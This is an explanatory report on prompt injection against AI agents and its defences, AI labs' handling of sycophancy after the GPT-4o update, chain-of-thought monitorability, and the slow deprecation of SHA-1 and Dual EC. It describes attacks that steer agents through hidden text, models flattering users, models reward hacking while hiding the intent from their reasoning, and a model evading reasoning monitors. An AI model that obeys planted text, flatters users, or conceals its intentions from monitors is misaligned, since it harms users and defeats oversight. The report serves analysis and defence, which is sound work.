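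By December 2025 the official view was close to Willison's. David C wrote that the flaw may never be "totally mitigated", and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In April, Google's Adam Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company does not solve the problem once and move on.

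| Date | Warnings and admissions | Products |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison names the flaw | |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues publish their study | Microsoft launches Bing Chat, which reads web pages |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic releases a test version of computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer |
| January 2025 | | OpenAI releases Operator, which acts in a browser on OpenAI's machines |
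| August 2025 | | Anthropic starts a small trial of Claude for Chrome, which acts in the user's own browser |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI releases Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent |
| December 2025 | The NCSC post and OpenAI doubt that a full solution will come | |
| April 2026 | Google says the same | |

The warnings did not stop any of these releases, and the later products could do more damage than Bing Chat because an agent in the user's own browser may be logged in to their e-mail and bank. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI's launch post for Atlas mostly referred readers to a document about an earlier product. The company's security chief later gave more detail. Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a shared document could steer the Atlas agent, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, which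 makes a competing browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams used this flaw to break AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026.

### What developers changed

One change was to restrict what an agent can reach. Atlas has a logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommends whenever the task doesn't need the user's accounts. Users can also limit the agent to particular sites. Makers of coding agents restrict access with sandboxes. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI come with a sandbox, while Claude Code's is optional.

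Developers also made agents ask for confirmation. Atlas asks before it completes a purchase or sends an e-mail. Claude Code originally asked before it ran commands or changed files.

The third change separates trusted from untrusted text. David C recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person, a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista had worked out in an online discussion. In the hospital, a model reading a patient's message could look up that patient's appointments but not anyone else's records. An ordinary program can enforce this even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. But the most convenient agents break the rule. Under it, an assistant that reads mail from strangers could no longer search its owner's files to answer them.

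In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a more flexible design called CaMeL. David C counts their paper among the first major publications on this approach. CaMeL uses two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the dentist's e-mail and add the appointment to a calendar. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to search the mail, extract the date and time, and create the calendar entry. The second model reads the e-mail and returns the date and time, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

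If the e-mail contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that wrote it never saw the e-mail. When a program does send something, CaMeL first checks a policy, such as one that lets a file go only to people who already have access to it. The attacker can still get a wrong date into the calendar, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the flow of data but doesn't check whether the information in an e-mail is true.

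On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without them. The drop is modest, but it comes mostly from requests like "do whatever the e-mail asks", where the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the e-mail. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if a policy requires approval too often, users will again approve actions carelessly.

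Filters that look for attacks can interfere more with an agent's work. A detector called PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needed. In one test with a small model, an agent using PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time while under attack, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The researchers who reported this had trained their own agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Those agents did slightly better than the original on ordinary tasks (64.95% against 61.86%), and standard attacks on them worked less than 0.5% of the time. But attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 especially vulnerable cases.

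### How often people use the limits

Many developers set up limits and then pay little attention to them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. While 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted what the agent could access, only 20% logged or audited its actions. And 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or using the internet, without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to do this as other developers.

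Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey is not representative, because people volunteered for it and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, mostly for suspiciously fast answers.

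*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published to justify a product change, reports from company records that users approve 97% of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the checks switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

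The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But most real users would have approved the command even if they were three times as careful. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans.

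Claude Code's auto mode replaced a weak human check with an automatic classifier that does better on average but can itself be fooled. Willison had already argued in 2022 that adding more AI was not a good enough defence, and David C prefers safeguards that do not depend on a language model. Anthropic compared its classifier with people clicking through requests, not with a sandbox, which blocks forbidden access even when the model or the user has been misled. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

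Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs. With the classifier on, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a comparable setting. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without the classifier, so the test gives little idea of how much the classifier adds. The testers had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model than the ones they tested. Defences often look strong against attacks that nobody has adapted to them, as the retests by Carlini and his colleagues showed.

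### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have found few real attacks, and fewer that did much damage. The best count comes from GitHub, where agents sort bug reports that any account holder can write. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for text that is invisible on the page but reaches an agent. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal passwords or other secrets. Nineteen targeted projects run by large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in nine cases the attacker had evidently studied how the project's agent worked.

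When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any once they removed the hidden comments. The low count of attacks is credible partly because Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, a security company that would gain from a higher one. They also checked the results by hand and found that only 32 of the 1,019 items their software had labelled as attacks were real. But they did not look for visible instructions, and could not tell whether any attack had worked on the real agents.

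They also found a risk in how projects use their own agents. Two thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI were messages that projects left for their own agents, such as a note that one agent had claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can imitate such a note. Ten projects recorded approvals or skipped checks this way, so forging these notes could help an attacker.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,300 instructions planted on the wider web, found mainly by searching 1.2 billion addresses. Many came from website owners who wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to detect automated visitors. In tests on 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and far less often when the page kept its structure. Google's scan found a 32% rise in malicious instructions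 between November 2025 and February 2026 but no sophisticated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Reports of particular attacks come mostly from companies that sell protection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security says it found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer and stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The firm said the agent makers had nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow such files. In *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a director at Check Point, another security company,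 told the French site Clubic that attackers got a company's log-reading agent to stop recording their activity. He did not name the company, so nobody else can check the story.

### Should companies release agents with a known flaw?

OpenAI defends releasing its Atlas agent by arguing that a company can find attacks before criminals do. It trained an automated attacker that can see the agent's private reasoning, which is hidden from outsiders. In one demonstration, a planted e-mail led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI used these attacks to train a more resistant model, which it gave to all Atlas users. The company compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has eliminated either, although people still use e-mail. Users do benefit, and the small number of attacks found so far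 supports release.

The comparison with scams is weaker than it looks because a scammer has to deceive each victim, while text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others. A low failure rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If the 0.09% rate from Anthropic's test held in practice, an attacker who reached a million agents would succeed about 900 times.

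Finding many attacks does not guarantee a strong defence. Researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. The first copy fell for new attacks in up to 19 of 40 cases, and the second in up to 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. The test was small, but the copy trained on more attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons.

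David C argues against carrying on as usual by citing the history of SQL injection. People first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become part of most websites. Defaults improved only after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave if companies build language models into most software without planning for prompt injection. The current rarity of attacks is weak evidence against such a wave, because agents with access to valuable accounts are still new.

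Whether release is reasonable depends on the agent's powers. A coding agent in a sandbox, with no passwords and no open internet connection, can do little harm even if an attack succeeds. Release is much harder to justify for a browser agent that reads any page while logged in to the user's accounts, because the main remaining safeguard is a confirmation request. People may read a request to spend money more carefully than one to run a command. Claude Code users, for example, rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. But a confirmation request before sending an e-mail doesn't stop the agent from first reading the messages in the user's inbox, and the people who wrote them never chose to take that risk.

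## Do AI laboratories act on warnings about their own training methods?

AI laboratories have acted on warnings about their training methods, in one case only after a public failure and in another partly before one occurred. Many laboratories use the same methods, but each runs its own version, can change it without waiting for others, and employs some of the best-informed critics.

One method trains a chatbot on human approval, which can teach it to flatter. The other rewards or penalises the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can make that reasoning a less faithful record of what the model is doing.

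### How ratings become a reward

To train a chatbot on approval, a laboratory shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. From many thousands of such choices it trains a second model, the preference model, to give any answer a score. A common way to fit the scores is to assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

where *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two answers. The chatbot then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage is called reinforcement learning.

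Suppose a user writes that he has stopped cracking his knuckles because it causes arthritis. A chatbot could reply that studies have not found such a link, or it could congratulate him. If 56 of 100 raters choose the congratulations, perhaps because they share his belief, the formula scores that answer 0.24 higher. Although the raters were almost evenly divided, the chatbot gains the extra 0.24 every time it agrees with the user. After enough training, it will nearly always agree, unless another part of the reward outweighs the gain.

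### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023, 32 researchers, mostly at universities, published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a review of the method's weaknesses that separates problems researchers might solve from limits built into the method. Three months later, a team at Anthropic published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which measured sycophancy, defined as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, in five chatbots made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

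The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When the user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. The chatbots also accepted false attributions. One correctly named John Donne as the author of a poem when asked directly, but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user said she wrote it.

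To find out whether the raters were responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views, and then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

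The team then tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures describe an unfavourable case, since the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also preferred the truthful answers overall but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

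The preference model's effect on the finished chatbot was less clear. Biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the team sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest, the chatbot repeated fewer mistakes and deferred less often to users' opinions. The chatbot was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training had contributed.

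Later research also attributes less of the flattery to raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper concludes that such data can encourage agreement in particular places but does not uniformly teach flattery.

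Sharma and colleagues had also tested a simple improvement. When they put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the preference model scored, the model selected less sycophantic answers. They recommended more broadly that laboratories stop relying on unaided ratings from non-experts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI instead updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users are less independent than Sharma and colleagues' raters, who judged answers to other people's mistaken beliefs, because a user may be rating an answer to their own.

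OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

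Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, its automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend long periods talking to each new model, said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discourage it, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

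The user trial was a weak check because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model to win. Detroit's photo line-ups had the same weakness, since they tended to repeat the error of the face search before them. The testers were judging something other than user approval, so their opinion deserved more weight than the number of testers alone would justify.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the release because it ran every copy of the model itself and still had the old version, whereas Duke University could not recall copies of its video dataset.

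In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it also announced changes to its release rules. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's impression. It would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

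OpenAI kept training on approval and on thumbs-up data, which it still described as often useful, but it changed how much weight these signals carried and what could stop a release. It has since held back a finished model, though not because of flattery. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

It is harder to establish whether today's models flatter less. Anthropic replaced Claude 1.3, the model that scored 98%, long ago. OpenAI's seven-point safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, has no figure for sycophancy. The 2026 study of preference data measured what raters reward, not how often a finished chatbot flatters its users. Sharma and colleagues published their tests, so an outsider could repeat them on a current model, though its maker may have trained it on the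 published questions.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Laboratories use other programs to check this text for signs of cheating or dangerous plans. The text is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and training can weaken that connection.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to repair software and rewards it when the repaired code passes a set of tests. The model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it will pass the tests without fixing the fault. A grader that sees only the final result may reward this cheating, but it gives the model no direct reason to leave the plan out of its reasoning. If the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points for such statements, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. If the model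 learns only to stop mentioning it, the laboratory loses its evidence of the cheating and the fault still isn't fixed.

In experiments reported in March 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised for writing about cheating continued to cheat, while its reasoning showed less of the intention. In July about 40 researchers published a joint warning that called the ability to monitor reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). They asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They also asked developers to publish the results with each model and weigh monitorability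 alongside capability when deciding what to train and release.

OpenAI had hidden the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users before either publication. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the joint warning, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main reason was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable, and the secondary reason was to make the model harder for others to copy. He says OpenAI has since "strived to maintain" a rule against supervising the reasoning in training.

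### Accidental breaches

OpenAI did not always keep to the rule. Its staff later ran a new detection system on past training and found that AI graders had been able to read the reasoning in part of the training of several recent models. Before publishing, they sent a draft of their findings to outside researchers at Redwood Research. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, and that a similar mistake by Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These percentages do not show which company's mistake did more damage, because that depends on how much the reasoning affected the graders' scores.

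OpenAI argued that its breach had probably done little harm, because graders gave much the same scores with or without access to the reasoning, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and did not find an effect on that measure. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the breach had raised. The remaining concern was that a grader's reaction to the reasoning could be too slight to show up in the comparison and still matter over a very long training run. OpenAI regards the true amount of training as commercially sensitive, but the reviewer guessed that the run produced ten trillion tokens. If that is right, and access to the reasoning affected 1% of the grader's 1.5%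 share, the grader's reaction would have influenced training on 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to leave worrying intentions out of their reasoning.

OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to its post. The reviewer still says the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected the company of selecting it, and also warns against focusing only on what graders can see. Rewarding a model's final answers can change how it reasons, and a laboratory that trains a new model on an older one's outputs can pass on any habit of concealment.

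On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published reinforcement learning guidelines saying that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is a recommendation, and OpenAI had previously broken the same rule with its own graders, so the guidelines are not evidence that no grader now sees the reasoning.

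### Monitorability falls anyway

Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of Astra, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it succeeded.

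OpenAI also said that Astra was better aligned, meaning it more reliably did what its makers intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring only if the monitors were equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models. If they relied partly on the models' written reasoning, a model that writes less about its intentions could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

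Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

Another likely cause was a design choice. A conventional language model passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. Astra first sends some of it back through earlier layers, so it can do more work between tokens. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, says this seems to make a model more capable and cheaper to run, but leaves less of its work in readable text. It cites an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds than the next best model of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought.

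Pachocki replied that the number of successive steps in Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several critics accepted that Astra itself might not be the main danger, but Fortune (2026) reports that they feared it would set a precedent and that rivals would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A shared rule is more attractive because a laboratory that gave up the technique alone might fall behind its competitors.

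OpenAI has met the joint warning's first two requests better than the third. It has published test data and code for others to use and added monitorability results to the documents for older models, back to o3. But it released GPT-6 Astra knowing that monitorability had fallen, and its summary does not explain how it weighed that against the gains. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the company's document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

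### Why the responses differed

When an OpenAI model became too flattering, ordinary users could see the problem, and OpenAI could reverse it in a day by restoring the old model. No comparable failure has forced laboratories to change how they handle models' written reasoning. Users do not see the full reasoning, so they would not notice if it became a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. The laboratories still had a reason to protect it, because they use it to supervise their own models.

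How much a laboratory had to give up also mattered. Keeping the reasoning from a grader probably sacrifices little, since the grader can still judge the result. Abandoning a design that makes models more capable is a much larger sacrifice, and OpenAI has not made it. The laboratories therefore acted in advance mainly where they had little to lose, and even there both OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally broke their rule.

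The cases also differ in how much outsiders can verify.

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o became more flattering in April 2025 | Anyone who used it before the reversal |
| User feedback helped to cause the flattery | Only OpenAI |
| Expert testers had doubts before the release | Only OpenAI |
| Graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% or 8% of training | Only the company that ran the training |
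| Astra can solve more problems without written reasoning | Outsiders with access to the model |
| Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's | OpenAI, since outsiders do not see the full reasoning and some of the tests use private data |

Companies have published several facts that embarrass them, including the breaches and Astra's decline, and these admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing. The companies' assurances that little harm resulted most need an outside check.

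Employees who talk to outside researchers can help with that check. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three such employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had worked on both the 2023 review and the Anthropic study, and a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* names him and Balesni as lead authors on the joint warning. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a research organisation it had invited to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In an open letter, the three asked laboratories that rely on monitorability for safety not to proceed with developments that would reduce it further.

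OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot verify this either, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Those assessors could check how often graders had seen the reasoning only if their contracts gave them access to the training records.

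## What can standards bodies and laws change, and how fast?

OpenAI and its critics agreed that keeping models' reasoning readable needs an industry-wide commitment. Cryptography has the longest record of whole industries giving up a flawed component. Standards bodies have helped, but much of the pressure came from governments, certifiers and browser makers that refused to accept the component. In two well-documented cases, the change took between six and twelve years from the public warning.

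### SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, so a digital signature can protect the whole file by signing only the hash. This protection fails if somebody can make two files with the same hash, called a collision, because a signature on one is then valid for the other. Browsers rely on such signatures to check a website's identity, which the site proves with a certificate, a small file signed by a company called a certificate authority. A forger who could make collisions might transfer the signature from a harmless certificate to a false one.

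NIST specified the hash function SHA-1 in 1995. Finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2<sup>80</sup> attempts. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) found a method that needed fewer than 2<sup>69</sup>, about 2,000 times less work. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *SHA-1 Broken*, wrote that the result "pretty much puts a bullet into SHA-1" for digital signatures. Bellovin (2005), in *SHA-1 cracked*, thought the attack was probably not a practical threat yet, but pointed out that a week earlier NIST had said there were no successful attacks. Both were right, since nobody published an actual collision for another twelve years.

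NIST reacted fairly quickly. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and required them to use the newer SHA-2 family after 2010. It did not hold to that date. It discouraged SHA-1 signatures in 2011 and disallowed them at the end of 2013, according to its *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017).

Browser makers did more to get everyone else to change. Sleevi (2014), in *Intent to Deprecate*, set out Google's plan to phase out SHA-1 certificates in Chrome, and found that about 12 organisations accounted for 92% of one large group of them. Two months later, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set requirements for certificates, passed *Ballot 118* (2014) by 27 votes to 1. It barred authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates to websites from January 2016. The motion's stated reason was that software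 makers had already announced they were dropping SHA-1.

Facebook, Twitter and Cloudflare objected that the timetable for phasing out SHA-1 certificates was too fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Breaks SHA-1, And Not A Moment Too Soon*. Some certificate authorities kept issuing them in 2016, and Google and Mozilla penalised those authorities. In *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, Whalley (2016) announced that from the end of January 2017 Chrome would show visitors to sites using these certificates a warning instead of the page.

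On 23 February 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) estimated that the computation took 6,500 years on ordinary processors and 110 years on graphics chips, spread over many machines. CWI (2017) headed its press release "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". Chrome and Firefox had begun rejecting SHA-1 certificates from public websites only a few weeks earlier, and Microsoft's browsers had not finished the change. A well-funded attacker could have made a collision earlier without publishing it.

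| Date | Step | Time since the attack of February 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | NIST tells federal agencies to move to SHA-2 | 1 year 1 month |
| End of 2013 | NIST disallows new SHA-1 signatures | 8 years 10 months |
| January 2016 | Authorities must stop issuing SHA-1 certificates to websites | 10 years 10 months |
| End of January 2017 | Chrome stops trusting them | 11 years 11 months |
| February 2017 | First published collision | 12 years |
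| September 2026 | Authorities must revoke the last SHA-1 intermediate certificates | 21 years 7 months |
| End of 2030 | NIST ends its remaining approval of SHA-1 | 25 years 10 months |

The last two rows concern uses that remained after a ban. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) dealt with certificates that authorities use to sign other certificates, some of which still carried SHA-1 signatures a decade after the ban on new ones. All 30 voters, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported it.

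The 26 years to 2030 overstate the delay, because some uses of SHA-1 do not depend on collisions. For example, a system may use SHA-1 with a secret key to check that nobody has altered a message, and the 2005 attack doesn't help a forger there. SHA-1 is still approved for such cases, according to a reply in Goldman's 2026 mailing-list thread, *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*. For signatures, which the 2005 attack did threaten, the lag was nine years in government and about twelve on the web.

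### Dual EC

SHA-1 was in so many programs that replacing it was bound to take time. Dual EC is a random number generator, which programs use to create secret keys, and anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. It was much easier to replace than SHA-1 because the NIST standard that included it also offered three faster alternatives.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together, so one can multiply a point by a whole number, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It publishes the first coordinate of *sQ* as its output and keeps the first coordinate of *sP* as its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From the output they can recover *sQ*, multiply it by *d*, and get

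*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which contains the next secret and so gives away all later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can simply try the 65,536 possibilities.

The points came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen reconstructed what happened from e-mails and drafts. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a way of generating *Q* that would have removed the suspicion, and had barred him from discussing that method publicly. In 2006 three academics showed in two papers that Dual EC's output was not properly random, and NIST standardised it that June anyway. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible back door. NIST declined to withdraw the generator, telling Schneier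 that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

This reply put the burden of proof on the critics, who could show that a key might exist but not that anyone held it. NIST could have generated a new *Q* without settling that question. Its standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and a developer who replaced the suspect points could not get the federal certification that government customers require.

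Dozens of commercial products offered Dual EC, even though most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it after 2007. It was also the default in BSAFE, a widely sold library from RSA Security. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. Certification was also a weak test of whether the generator worked, since the certified version of OpenSSL, another popular library, had a bug that made Dual EC fail every time.

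On 5 September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST (2013) advised against using Dual EC that month, and RSA followed less than two weeks later, according to Threatpost. NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) left the generator out, and the final version, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), appeared in June 2015. NIST's advice came six years after the Microsoft researchers' warning, and the final standard came seven years and ten months after it.

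The newspapers had added evidence of intent, while the mathematics had stayed the same. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) quotes NIST giving "the lack of public confidence" as one of its reasons for removing the algorithm.

Juniper Networks' customers were exposed for longer. The company added Dual EC to the software of its NetScreen network devices in 2008, after the warning, with a *Q* of its own. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another that would let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper had said in 2013 that a second generator protected the output, but because of a programming error it never ran. After the 2015 announcement, Juniper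 promised to replace Dual EC in the first half of 2016, according to ITPro's *Juniper Networks to ditch alleged NSA eavesdropping code*.

### What a withdrawn standard compels

A NIST standard directly binds only American federal agencies. It also affects companies because agencies must buy encryption software that a NIST programme has validated, and that software must be revalidated every five years. NIST says that the government may not buy modules that still use SHA-1 after 2030. Modules with SHA-1 among their approved functions will go on a "historical" list. According to NIST, agencies should not buy listed modules but may decide whether to keep using the ones they have.

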